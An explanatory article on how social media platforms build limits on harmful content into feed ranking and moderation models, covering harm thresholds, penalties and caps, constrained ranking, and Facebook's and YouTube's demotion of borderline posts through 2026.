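# Building limits on harmful content into ranking and moderation models

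## How feeds are ranked and moderated, and where a constraint can go

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform assembles for one user at a given moment. Feeds once showed the newest posts first. On most large platforms today, a ranking model orders posts by scoring them for each user, mostly on how likely that user is to click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Platforms call these actions engagement. Separate moderation models estimate whether a post belongs to a category that the platform forbids or wants to limit, such as hate speech, graphic violence or the promotion of self-harm.

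A post can score high on both predicted engagement and predicted harm. The platform has to decide how much engagement it will give up to keep that post off the screen, and it writes this decision into the software as a number. Depending on where that number is applied and the formula that uses it, the same harm score can remove a post permanently, move it down a few places or have no effect.

### From billions of posts to one screen

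Running a large model on every post for every user would take far too long, so platforms narrow down the posts in stages. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023) describes this process in unusual detail for Explore, the Instagram page of photos and videos matched to a user's interests. Explore uses four stages: retrieval, a light first ranking, a heavier second ranking and a final re-ranking.

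Retrieval relies heavily on a "two-tower" neural network. One half turns Instagram's data about the user into a string of numbers, the other half does the same for a post, and training makes the two strings more similar when the user engages with the post. Since neither half needs the other's data, Meta can compute the numbers for posts ahead of time and look up the closest matches when the user opens the app. But such a model cannot use facts about the pair, such as how often this user has liked this author, which are usually the most informative. The first ranking stage is also a two-tower model, which Meta trains to predict which posts the heavy model would rank highest, so only the heavy model uses data about the pair.

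According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, by June 2026 retrieval brought in up to 1,500 items and the heavy model ranked 100 of them. Facebook's main feed draws on a smaller pool, the posts of friends, Pages and groups, from which a light model keeps about 500, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes a wider funnel for LinkedIn's feed, which first cuts billions of posts to tens of thousands and then uses a model to score those within about 120 milliseconds.

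The heavy model on Explore does not produce one verdict. It gives a separate probability for each thing the user might do. A formula then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the welcome actions and subtracts the unwelcome ones. With invented weights of 1 for a click, 5 for a like and 20 for a tap on "see less", it looks like this:

value = 1 × P(click) + 5 × P(like) − 20 × P(see less)

The real formula has more terms, and engineers tune its weights. A post with a 10% chance of a click, a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance that the user taps "see less" has a value of 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.10. If the chance of a "see less" tap doubles to 2%, the value drops to −0.10, so a rare negative signal with a large weight can push a post far down the feed. Facebook similarly combines predictions from over 100 models, and X has published the code of a ranking system that also uses negative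 weights.

Platforms presumably care about revenue and about people coming back next year, but they train ranking models on engagement because it provides immediate feedback. As the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), nobody can measure how one post in one feed affects loyalty a year later, whereas every post on the screen yields a record of whether the user engaged.

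### Where moderation models come in

On Meta's platforms, moderation can act at nearly every stage of the funnel. Facebook excludes posts flagged for breaking its Community Standards from the initial pool, so they never receive a ranking score. On Explore, one retrieval method searches for items similar to those a user has liked or saved. Meta first removes sexual or objectionable images and heavily reported posts from that history so that the search doesn't retrieve more like them. *Ranking and Content* lists the likelihood of nudity, graphic violence or another violation among Meta's ranking signals. Meta combines predictions that a post is "problematic" with all its other predictions to produce the final order. It publishes less about these signals than about the rest, to avoid helping people game them. In the final re-ranking on Explore, Meta can still drop or lower an item because of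 its integrity score, even if the item ranked high on value.

Excluding a post early takes little compute and keeps it out entirely, but the moderation model must have examined the post before anyone asked for it. A check at the end examines only about a hundred posts, so it can be slower and more careful. But if many of those posts are harmful, few are left to fill the screen.

The value formula subtracts P(see less), which predicts one person's displeasure rather than harm. Facebook similarly lowers posts that a user is likely to hide, report or answer with an angry reaction. These penalties limit harmful content when it repels the viewer. Someone who seeks out videos that glorify starvation will not tap "see less", so the predicted displeasure stays low however dangerous the video is. Limiting such videos requires a harm score that does not depend on the viewer's taste.

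### What a harm score is worth

A moderation model typically gives a post a score between 0 and 1, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold it has chosen. For instance, in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (2026), Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak had a language model read the titles and descriptions of YouTube videos and counted a video as harmful if its score passed 0.8.

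Recall and precision measure how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. When a harm is rare, a classifier with high recall can still have very low precision, which people often don't expect.

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The classifier has 90% recall, so it flags 900 of these and misses 100. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless posts. Of the 10,890 flagged posts, 900 are harmful, which gives a precision of about 8%.

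The low precision comes from the large number of harmless posts in a real feed, not from a flaw in the classifier. On a test set in which half the posts are harmful, the same model would have a precision of about 99%. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless one knows the mix of posts it was measured on. The YouTube classifier of Li and colleagues reached 93.9% accuracy on held-out videos. If it misclassified harmful and harmless videos at the same rate, its precision would be around 1.5% when 0.1% of videos are harmful, as in the example.

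Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 600 of the 1,000 harmful posts but cuts the false-positive rate to 0.05%, or about 500 posts. Precision rises to roughly 55%, but 400 harmful posts are missed instead of 100. Which setting is better depends on what happens to a flagged post. Deleting ten thousand innocent posts would cause a scandal, but most authors would never notice if their posts moved down a few places.

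The figures above count posts, but platforms often report prevalence, the share of all content views that go to harmful content. If every post in the example drew the same number of views, prevalence would be 0.1%. If the ranking model gave each harmful post five times the views of a harmless one, prevalence would be about 0.5%, even with the same uploads and classifier. A platform can therefore lower prevalence by changing only its ranking.

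### Filter, penalty and constraint

Write u for the engagement that the ranking model predicts for a post, and h for the probability of harm that the moderation model assigns to it. A limit on harm can then take these forms:

- Hard filter: show a post only if h < t, where t is the threshold.
- Penalty: rank posts by u − λh, where λ (lambda) sets how much engagement one unit of predicted harm cancels.
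- Constraint: choose the posts with the largest total u, provided that total h ≤ c.

If the probabilities are accurate, the total in the constraint is the expected number of harmful posts on the screen. A cap of 0.10 allows, on average, one harmful post in every ten feeds.

In this example, a feed has two slots and three candidate posts. Post A has a predicted engagement of 10 and a harm probability of 0.02, B has 9 and 0.30, and C has 7 and 0.01. The table lists the two posts each rule selects, first with these numbers and then after one change to B at a time.

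| | No limit | Filter at 0.25 | Penalty with λ = 10 | Cap at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B as given (9, 0.30) | A, B | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| B's engagement rises to 12 | A, B | A, C | A, B | A, C |
| Classifier scores B at 0.05 | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B |

Without the cap, the feed shows A and B, which together have 19 units of engagement and a total harm of 0.32, or about one harmful post in every three such feeds. The cap rules out that pair and also B and C (0.31), leaving A and C with 17 units, 2 fewer than without the cap. A penalty gives the same result once λ passes 2/0.29, or about 6.9, because C's score, 7 − 0.01λ, then exceeds B's, 9 − 0.30λ. At λ = 10, B scores 6.0 and C scores 6.9.

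In the second row, B starts to spread and its predicted engagement rises to 12. Its penalised score is now 12 − 3 = 9, which puts it back on the screen even though it is just as harmful as before. The filter and the cap still exclude B because predicted engagement doesn't affect whether it is admissible. This is the best argument for a filter or a cap, since a platform should worry most about harmful posts that are spreading fast. The argument for a penalty is that classifiers make mistakes. At 8% precision, a filter hides about eleven harmless posts for every harmful one, whereas a penalty lets a post that people value highly stay in the feed despite a doubtful score.

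A filter and a cap also behave differently in longer feeds. Twenty posts that each have a 0.20 probability of being harmful would all pass a filter set at 0.25, but the expected number of harmful posts in the feed would be four. A cap limits that total. But in a long feed, a generous cap can admit a single post that is very probably harmful, which a filter would have stopped. A platform can use both a filter and a cap.

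In the third row, the classifier wrongly gives B an h of only 0.05, perhaps because its author replaced a telling word with a code word. The total for A and B is then 0.07, under the cap. B also passes the filter easily, and its penalised score of 8.5 is higher than C's 6.9. All three rules let the original B through because they all depend on the incorrect h.

Real systems are more complicated than the three-post example, and a penalty can have a larger or smaller effect than its size suggests. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network while the platform made each user less likely to see it. A 10% reduction barely changed how many people the post reached, while a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, but a sharp drop like this is plausible for anything that spreads from person to person, because the chain dies out once the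 rate of resharing falls below some threshold.

There is also tentative evidence that replacing harmful items may work less well than ranking them lower. Li and colleagues ran automated browsers on YouTube for 30 rounds of recommendations, with 1,000 browsers in each condition. In some conditions they sorted the recommended videos by harm score alone, which is equivalent to a penalty so large that engagement no longer affects the ranking. In others they replaced every video over a harm threshold with a random harmless one. Sorting reduced harmful recommendations in YouTube's own later homepage results more than replacement did, by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points depending on the browser's earlier viewing history. The researchers guess that the random substitutes confused the recommender. The harm scores came from a classifier that did not analyze the videos themselves.

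### The price of a tighter limit

Penalties and constraints are more closely related than the table suggests. The link is the Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for turning a problem with a limit into one without. Instead of maximising total u under the cap, one maximises

total u − λ × (total h − c)

For any fixed λ the term with c is a constant, so the best feed consists of the posts with the highest u − λh, as it does with the penalty. The multiplier is the value of λ at which the penalised ranking just meets the cap. It measures how much engagement the platform would gain, at the margin, by allowing one more unit of harm, or lose by allowing one less. Economists call this a shadow price.

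In the two-slot example, loosening the harm cap raises engagement at a fixed rate, provided the platform may vary the second slot from one visit to the next. Suppose it shows B on a fraction p of visits and C on the others. Average engagement is then 17 + 2p and average harm is 0.03 + 0.29p. A cap of 0.10 on average harm allows a p of about 0.24, which gives about 17.5 units of engagement. Each further 0.01 of permitted harm adds about 0.07 units, a rate of 2/0.29, or 6.9 per unit of harm. This is also the penalty per unit of harm at which C overtook B.

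When B's engagement rises to 12, λ jumps to 5/0.29, or about 17. A penalty of 10, which was more than enough to enforce the cap before, is now too small, which is why B came back in the second row of the table. So a platform can enforce a cap with a penalty only if it keeps recomputing λ as posts and tastes change. The cap in this version also holds only on average. On about a quarter of visits, the user gets A and B together, with a total harm of 0.32.

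Platforms already do a slow version of this recomputation. Explore has hundreds of adjustable parameters, including the weights in the value formula. One way Meta tunes them is Bayesian optimisation, which tests settings on live traffic and uses the results to choose the next ones to try. Engineers specify the metric they want to raise and the largest drop they will accept in certain others. This is a constrained optimisation problem, solved once for all users, and a harm metric could be one of the constrained metrics. The process can take more than a month to converge, so it can't respond to a post that spreads within hours.

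### Solving the constraint while the user waits

Redoing the calculation for each feed is hard under a cap because whether a post can stay depends on which other posts are on the list. Without a cap, each post's place depends on its own score, so ranking is just sorting. The two-slot example has three candidates and therefore only three pairs to check, but choosing 10 posts from 500 gives about 2.5 × 10²⁰ combinations, not counting the order of the posts.

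A live recommendation system has only around 50 milliseconds to rank items. *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* (Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi, 2022) starts from the finding that people notice a delay of about 100 milliseconds, and sending data back and forth uses up part of that time.

The ranking problem can be written with tables. Entry (i, j) of table U is the value of putting item i in position j. Table P has a 1 where an item takes a position and a 0 everywhere else. The goal is to choose P to maximise the sum of U × P, multiplied entry by entry. Each constraint k has its own table A and minimum b, and the sum of A × P must be at least b. A cap c on harm h fits this form with the signs reversed, with −h as the entries of A and −c as the minimum. Positions further down the list count for less because fewer people look there. The discount in the experiments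 was 1/log₂(j + 1), which is 1 for the top position, 0.63 for the second and 0.29 for the tenth.

If every entry in P must be 0 or 1, the constrained problem is intractable at realistic sizes. The usual remedy is to allow fractions, as when B was shown on a quarter of visits. This turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software can solve, but too slowly. Tkachenko and colleagues note that even a purpose-built solver from 2020 could not keep to the time limit with more than 500 items and more than 5 constraints.

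They solved the full problem offline, where there is more time, rather than live. They did this for a sample of users and recorded the resulting multipliers. They then trained a simple model to predict a user's multipliers from the user's characteristics. It finds the ten most similar users in the sample and averages their multipliers, giving closer neighbours more weight. When a new user arrives, the system predicts the multipliers, adds the resulting bonuses and penalties to each item's score, and sorts. The paper proves that sorting gives the best arrangement for those adjusted scores when the discount by position is the same for every item, as it is here. Sorting 1,000 items takes on the order of 10,000 steps, while the general matching method would need up to a billion.

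At exactly the right multiplier, some items tie, as B and C do at 6.9, and the sort may then pick the combination that breaks the limit. The researchers raise the multipliers very slightly (by 0.01%, say) so that the sort picks the combination that meets the limit.

They tested the method on MovieLens film ratings, with 750 users in the sample and 250 held out, and on a small set of news ratings from 24 people. The system ranked 1,000 items within 50 milliseconds, under five constraints for films and eight for news. According to Columbia Business School's summary for practitioners, *Fast and Ethical* (2022), the researchers knew of no earlier report of problems that size being solved live. On the film data, full optimisation took several thousand times as long and satisfied the constraints only 2 percentage points more often. Using one average set of multipliers for everybody did 15 points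 worse than using personal ones.

The speed should carry over to limits on harm, because the arithmetic does not depend on what A measures. Reliability is more of a worry, because the predicted multipliers satisfied all the film constraints for roughly 90% of users with lists of 50 items and 98% with longer ones. That is fine for a quota of science fiction but rather poor for a limit that is supposed to hold regardless of what the platform gives up to meet it. A platform could fix this with fairly little computation by adding up h over the finished list and dropping posts until the total is within the limit.

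The finding on lost engagement carries over least to limits on harmful content. The constraints in these tests concerned topics and release years, and they barely lowered the totals. On the film data, the unconstrained ranking's total was higher by about 0.3% of the average total. (A footnote in the paper lists it as lower, which cannot be right for a true maximum, since removing a limit never lowers it.) There are plenty of good films on any topic, so a quota rarely forces out something much better. These totals were also the recommender's predictions, with no live users involved.

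A limit on prevalence raises a further difficulty because it applies to the whole platform and so ties all users' feeds together. *Application of Constrained Optimization Models to Recommender Systems* (Seymen, 2023) distinguishes constraints within one user's list from constraints across many lists, and identifies constraints across lists as the main reason such optimisation scales badly. Using the same multiplier for all users avoids this problem, but the limit then holds only on average, and some users may see far more than their share of harmful content.

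### Whether harmful posts earn more engagement

Harmful posts can engage users, so a ranking model may not bury them unprompted. The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms, consumed less content and saw fewer advertisements. The experiment had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), an account by one of the researchers. A companion survey experiment suggested that people engage with toxic posts out of curiosity about the argument rather than enjoyment.

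Harmful content can rise in a ranking even if the average user doesn't like it. In the experiments behind *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), people with more extreme views were more likely to engage actively. A ranking that rewards engagement therefore gives them more weight and moves the content they favour up, where everyone else is more likely to click on it. The setting was artificial, as the paper acknowledges, but the mechanism requires few conditions.

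Other evidence is only correlational. For *The Body as Status* (2026), experts rated TikTok fitness videos and found that the more harmful ones had drawn more engagement on every measure. The study covered a single niche and does not show whether the harm attracted the engagement. Facebook similarly found in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content.

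Still, how much engagement a limit loses depends on which posts it removes and what replaces them. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) proposes a gate for X's ranking that uses no harm score. The ranking would amplify a post only if it is predicted to get enough effortful engagement, such as replies and quote posts with written comments. In simulation, the gate reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts without reducing engagement at any setting, because the top of the feed stayed the same and the exposure went to posts with higher expected engagement. This result is encouraging, but it has not been tested on live users, and the field experiment that did involve them found a loss of engagement.

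## Facebook and YouTube: demoting posts that come close to breaking the rules

Borderline content comes close to breaking a platform's rules but is still allowed. Examples include a sexually suggestive photo without nudity and an insult that falls just short of the definition of hate speech. In the late 2010s, Facebook and YouTube chose to leave such posts up but show them to fewer people, a practice known as demotion.

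Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, set out the reasoning in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, a note dated 15 November 2018. Facebook was still using it to explain its approach in June 2020, when an employee emailed the full text to Dutch officials. The email is now in the files of the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020).

### The incentive near the line

Zuckerberg wrote that, on average, people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they later tell the company they didn't like it. According to the company's research, this happens "no matter where we draw the lines". He said the pattern held for almost every category of content, including revealing photos and offensive posts that do not count as hate speech. He gave no figures for how steeply engagement rises.

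The claim can hold even though most users don't know where the line is. If engagement simply rises with how provocative a post is, the most engaging posts that Facebook allows will always be the ones nearest the line. If Facebook bans those, the next most provocative posts take their place. Zuckerberg therefore thought stricter rules would not solve the problem, because publishers who depend on engagement would still gain by posting as close to the new line as they could.

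His remedy was to give posts less distribution the closer they come to the line. Suppose a mild post gets 4 reactions per 100 views, a post right at the line gets 8, and the ranking model distributes views in proportion to those reaction rates. The post at the line then gets twice the exposure, and halving its score only cancels that advantage. For provocation to reduce a post's exposure, Facebook has to cut the score by more than half, so the demotion has to grow faster than engagement between the two posts.

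In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average. When it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. It also points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round. This comparison is weak evidence because views depend partly on what YouTube recommends, and YouTube was already demoting flat-earth videos.

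The watch-time result doesn't necessarily contradict Zuckerberg. People may well click on a lurid video and then be less inclined to keep watching YouTube. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on both companies' platforms, so YouTube's result probably doesn't hold for every kind of unpleasant content.

### From a rater's opinion to a lower score

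To pick videos to demote, YouTube starts with outside evaluators, who rate videos using public guidelines. According to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*, these are the same guidelines Google uses for search results, and the evaluators are separate from the reviewers who enforce the site's rules. Each video receives up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on medical claims, as YouTube explained in December 2019 in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. The evaluators consider, among other things, whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm.

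YouTube combines the answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or contain harmful misinformation. It then trains a classifier to predict these judgments for videos that nobody has rated. The models process hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, and the recommender demotes whatever they classify as borderline.

Facebook likewise trains models to detect borderline posts. It also demotes posts that its models flag as possible violations but that a human has yet to review, according to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). This temporary demotion is useful when the classifier's confidence is too low to justify deletion.

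Neither company has published the formula that turns a classifier's score into a demotion. A natural choice is a multiplier that shrinks the ranking score as the classifier becomes more confident, for instance

demoted score = u × (1 − 1.5h)

with a floor of zero, where u is predicted engagement and h the classifier's score. Unlike a fixed penalty, a multiplier takes more from a post that is spreading. In the earlier three-post example, the penalty let B back in when its predicted engagement rose to 12. The multiplier would cut B to 6.6 and leave C at 6.9, so B would stay off. It would come back at about 12.5, though, so high engagement can still outweigh this kind of demotion. Once h passes two thirds, the score is zero and the demotion works much like a hard filter.

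The multiplier also uses the classifier's confidence as a measure of how bad a post is. A classifier may assign a 95% probability that one video is mildly misleading and only a 40% probability that another promotes a dangerous cure, and the formula would demote the first one more. Zuckerberg's curve requires an estimate of how close each post comes to breaking the rules, which is harder to learn from raters than a yes-or-no answer.

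### YouTube's 70%

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would begin recommending less borderline content and less content "that could misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about events such as 9/11. The change would affect less than 1% of the content on the site, and at first only a very small set of videos in the United States. The videos would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to the channel's subscribers.

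By December YouTube had made more than 30 changes and reported a 70% average drop in watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation. The figure covers only viewing in the United States that came from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. According to a footnote in the December post, YouTube compared the average for 28 days in September and October 2019 with January, when it first took action. On a later policy page, YouTube shortened this to a 70% drop on "non-subscribed, recommended content", leaving out that the figure applies only to borderline content and harmful misinformation.

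The fall in total viewing of borderline videos depends on how much of that viewing had come from those recommendations. If half of it had, and viewing through subscriptions, searches and links stayed the same, the total fell by 35%. YouTube did not publish the share, the hours watched or the list of videos, and it did not explain how it identified the borderline videos it counted. If it used the same classifier that demotes videos, any borderline video the classifier missed would have been neither demoted nor counted.

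### What outside audits could check

Without that data, researchers could not test the 70% figure directly, but they could still check whether YouTube was recommending fewer videos of the kind it said it was targeting.

The closest check is by Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the newest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. They then used a classifier to flag conspiracy videos among each day's 1,000 most recommended, based on titles, transcripts and comments. On a separate test set, the classifier had a precision of 78% and a recall of 86%. To allow for false alarms, they weighted each flagged video by its estimated probability of being conspiratorial.

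Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations at their peak around the end of 2018 and about 3% at the low point in mid-2019. The researchers judged this mostly consistent with YouTube's claimed reductions of 50% in June and 70% in December. But when they gave more weight to recommendations from popular videos, the share of conspiracy videos rebounded after May 2019 and ended up only 40% lower than at the January announcement. The announcement also came shortly after the peak, so part of the fall might have happened anyway.

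Faddoul and colleagues also found that YouTube seemed to select videos mostly by channel. Ten channels that had together supplied over 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 dropped below 0.5%, while five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, together rose from under 0.5% to 25%. YouTube rarely recommended videos on the three topics it had named, but it kept recommending videos about prophecies, QAnon and secret NASA programmes. The audit covered only recommendations to viewers with no viewing history, and the researchers expected people who already watched conspiracy videos to see more of them.

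A demoted video can still spread through links on other sites. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, compared how often people posted YouTube links on Twitter and Reddit before and after the announcement. On both sites, sharing declined for videos labelled as conspiracy theories and for videos from a set of politically extreme channels. But on Reddit, sharing of videos from conspiracy-oriented channels in general jumped, perhaps because attention moved to their less blatant material. Since YouTube doesn't identify the videos it demotes, the researchers had to guess from earlier audits which ones it had demoted.

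*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) studied real viewers instead of simulated ones, recording the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, including the recommendations YouTube showed them. Among people who did not subscribe to any "alternative" or extremist channel, only 3% watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it. Most viewing of these channels came from a small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment, who often subscribed to them or arrived through links. These results could mean that demotion worked or that YouTube had never recommended such videos much, and the study has no data from before 2019 to distinguish the two.

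Volunteers for Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* flagged 3,362 videos they regretted watching between July 2020 and May 2021, and 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. Mozilla blamed the algorithm, but Faddoul and colleagues cite a figure that puts recommendations at roughly 70% of all viewing on YouTube. Regretted videos may therefore have been no more likely than others to come from recommendations.

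The more recent *MythTriage* (2025) suggests that YouTube viewers can still reach misinformation on at least one medical subject. The researchers followed YouTube's recommendations through five levels, looking for myths about opioid addiction. Such myths were supported by 4.9% of recommended videos at the first level and only 0.3% at the fifth. But when the video being watched supported a myth, 12.7% of recommendations led to another that did at the first level, and 22.2% at the fifth.

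### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

Facebook tested demoting posts based on a broader idea of harm than its own rules. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described the tests using internal documents. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and demoted those posts in the feed.

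The first version made objectionable posts less visible. According to an internal summary, the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", the number of times people opened Facebook, which executives watched closely. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version. Roose and colleagues do not report how much sessions fell in the first experiment.

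The weaker version may have lost so much less engagement because a weak penalty only replaces harmful posts that were nearly tied with harmless ones. Suppose each harmful post competes with a harmless one for a place on the screen, and its lead in predicted engagement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units. A penalty of 4 replaces the 40% of harmful posts that lead by less than 4, losing an average of 2 units of engagement for each, or 0.8 units per harmful post in the pool. A penalty of 2 replaces 20%, losing an average of 1 unit for each, or 0.2 units per harmful post in the pool. The weaker penalty thus achieves half the reduction in harm with a quarter of the engagement loss.

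Applying the weak penalty to twice as many posts would restore the original number of replacements while losing half as much engagement. But the added posts are presumably milder or more doubtful cases, so replacing them does less good. That would fit what Facebook saw. It's also possible that sessions fell slightly in the second experiment and the test was too small to detect it.

In this case, Facebook held engagement fixed and reduced harm as far as that allowed, which is nearly the opposite of a constraint on harm. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, told the reporters that Facebook never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. But according to the summary, the company tried something else because sessions fell.

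Ranking changes that made it through this process still seem to have had some effect. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021*, attributed a fall in the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook over three quarters in a row to these changes and better detection, but did not separate their effects.

### The 2022 ranking fault

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The ranking system should have demoted posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods, but those posts were gaining views. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. According to an internal report that The Verge obtained, the system had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

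The best-known figure from the episode is a 30% rise in views. The Verge clarified that this was the maximum rise, and that it applied to accounts designated as repeat misinformation offenders. Fortune (2022) repeated the figure without that clarification, as though views of objectionable posts in general had risen by 30%.

The internal report also estimated that the fault had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". The Jakarta Post (2022) reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, countered that the bug affected "only a very small number of views" because most posts are not eligible for demotion. These claims could both be true if the report's estimate includes every view that passed through the faulty system and Meta's includes only views of posts that should have ranked lower. Meta confirmed five separate episodes, called the increases small and temporary,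 and said its systems for deleting rule-breaking posts had kept working.

Meta traced the bug to 2019, more than two years before anyone noticed its effects. A fault like this is hard to spot because the platform allows every post involved. Users report the forbidden posts that appear when a filter breaks, but a broken demotion leaves some permitted posts a few places too high, and each feed looks normal. The platform has to track the total number of views that go to posts with high harm scores. It could also switch demotion off for a small random group of users and compare their feeds with everyone else's, since finding no difference would mean the demotion isn't working.

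### The dispute over hidden demotion

This invisibility also troubles people whose posts are demoted, whether correctly or by mistake. Authors can see when Facebook has deleted a post, but when it demotes one, they see only that fewer people responded, which can also happen when a post is uninteresting. Critics call this hidden demotion shadow banning. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), a legal article, draws the same comparison between deletion and deliberate reductions in visibility on YouTube and X.

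Each platform permits the posts it demotes, and many are lawful political speech. When YouTube announced its 2019 change, Holtvluwer, in *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content*, demanded clear standards and warned that the range of acceptable opinion would shrink. It did not help that a spokesperson told Gizmodo "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies" and pointed to the outside evaluators. The evaluators rate only a sample of videos and a model decides the rest, so a creator has no obvious person with whom to dispute a decision.

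Politics became an issue with Facebook's classifier for "hate bait", meaning posts that break no rule but attract floods of hateful comments. Facebook used the classifier on groups but not on pages. Two people familiar with the decision told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this, arguing that it would punish publishers for what their followers wrote and let anyone bury a page by spamming it with toxic comments. Such spamming is a serious problem for any demotion that relies on signals other users can fake.

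YouTube responds to the charge of censorship mainly by saying that it restricts only recommendations, so anyone who wants a video can still find it. It argues against deleting borderline videos on the grounds that misinformation changes quickly and people often disagree about what counts as misinformation. Zuckerberg proposed letting users turn off the demotion of borderline posts, since those posts break no rules. These replies are a better answer to the complaint that demotion silences people than to the complaint that it is secret.

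In September 2021, Facebook published a list of the types of content it demotes, but not how much each demotion reduces a post's reach. Officials told The Verge that they feared people would game the system. That is a fair reason to keep a classifier's signals secret, but a poor one for not telling people that their posts have been demoted or for withholding the overall error rate. Buntain and colleagues thought removing videos from recommendations could be a good compromise between deletion and promotion, but warned that a lack of transparency would feed suspicions of censorship and hinder research.

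### Where the policies stand in 2026

YouTube's policy has stayed essentially the same since 2019. By March 2021, YouTube had extended its reduced recommendations of borderline content to every market, according to its guide to recommendations. Its stated goal is to keep views of borderline content that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views.

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta's moderation had reached "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Hendrix (2025) summarised the plan: Meta would replace fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users, drop some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, and change how it enforced its rules. In its announcement, *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, Meta added that it was getting rid of most demotions of posts that its systems only predicted might break the rules, and would require more confidence before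 demoting the rest. Meta still demotes some posts, using predictions that a post is "problematic" when it orders the feed, and Instagram has separate limits for teenagers. In a report on the European Union updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating how the January 2025 changes applied to its products.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that wrongful enforcement in the United States had fallen by half, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a fall of more than 75%. But as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that enforces less will make fewer mistakes anyway. If Meta went from 1,000 removals with 100 errors to 500 removals with 50, it would halve its mistakes without getting any better at identifying which posts break its rules.

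Meta first published its precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. The figures leave out demotions, and with no earlier figure on the same basis, nobody outside Meta can tell whether precision has improved. In the following quarter, the error rate was steady except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*.

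Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled as a share of views, to about one view in 500. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports an increase from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives 0.15–0.16% for the last quarter of 2025 and 0.20–0.21% for the second quarter of 2026.

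The January 2025 changes probably explain only part of this. Meta attributed the first increase partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes and partly to users sharing more such content. It attributed increases in the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and checked their work, which would make figures from before and after hard to compare. It attributed the 2026 increase to real-world events. Most other categories were stable between the end of 2025 and mid-2026. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after Meta began using large language models to catch posts it had been missing.

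None of these reports shows what happened to borderline content. Meta's prevalence figures count only views of posts that break its rules, so they leave out views of posts that come close to breaking them. When Meta relaxes a rule, the posts it now allows also drop out of the figures, so prevalence can fall even if users see the same posts as before.

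## X: negative weights and safety filters in a published ranking system

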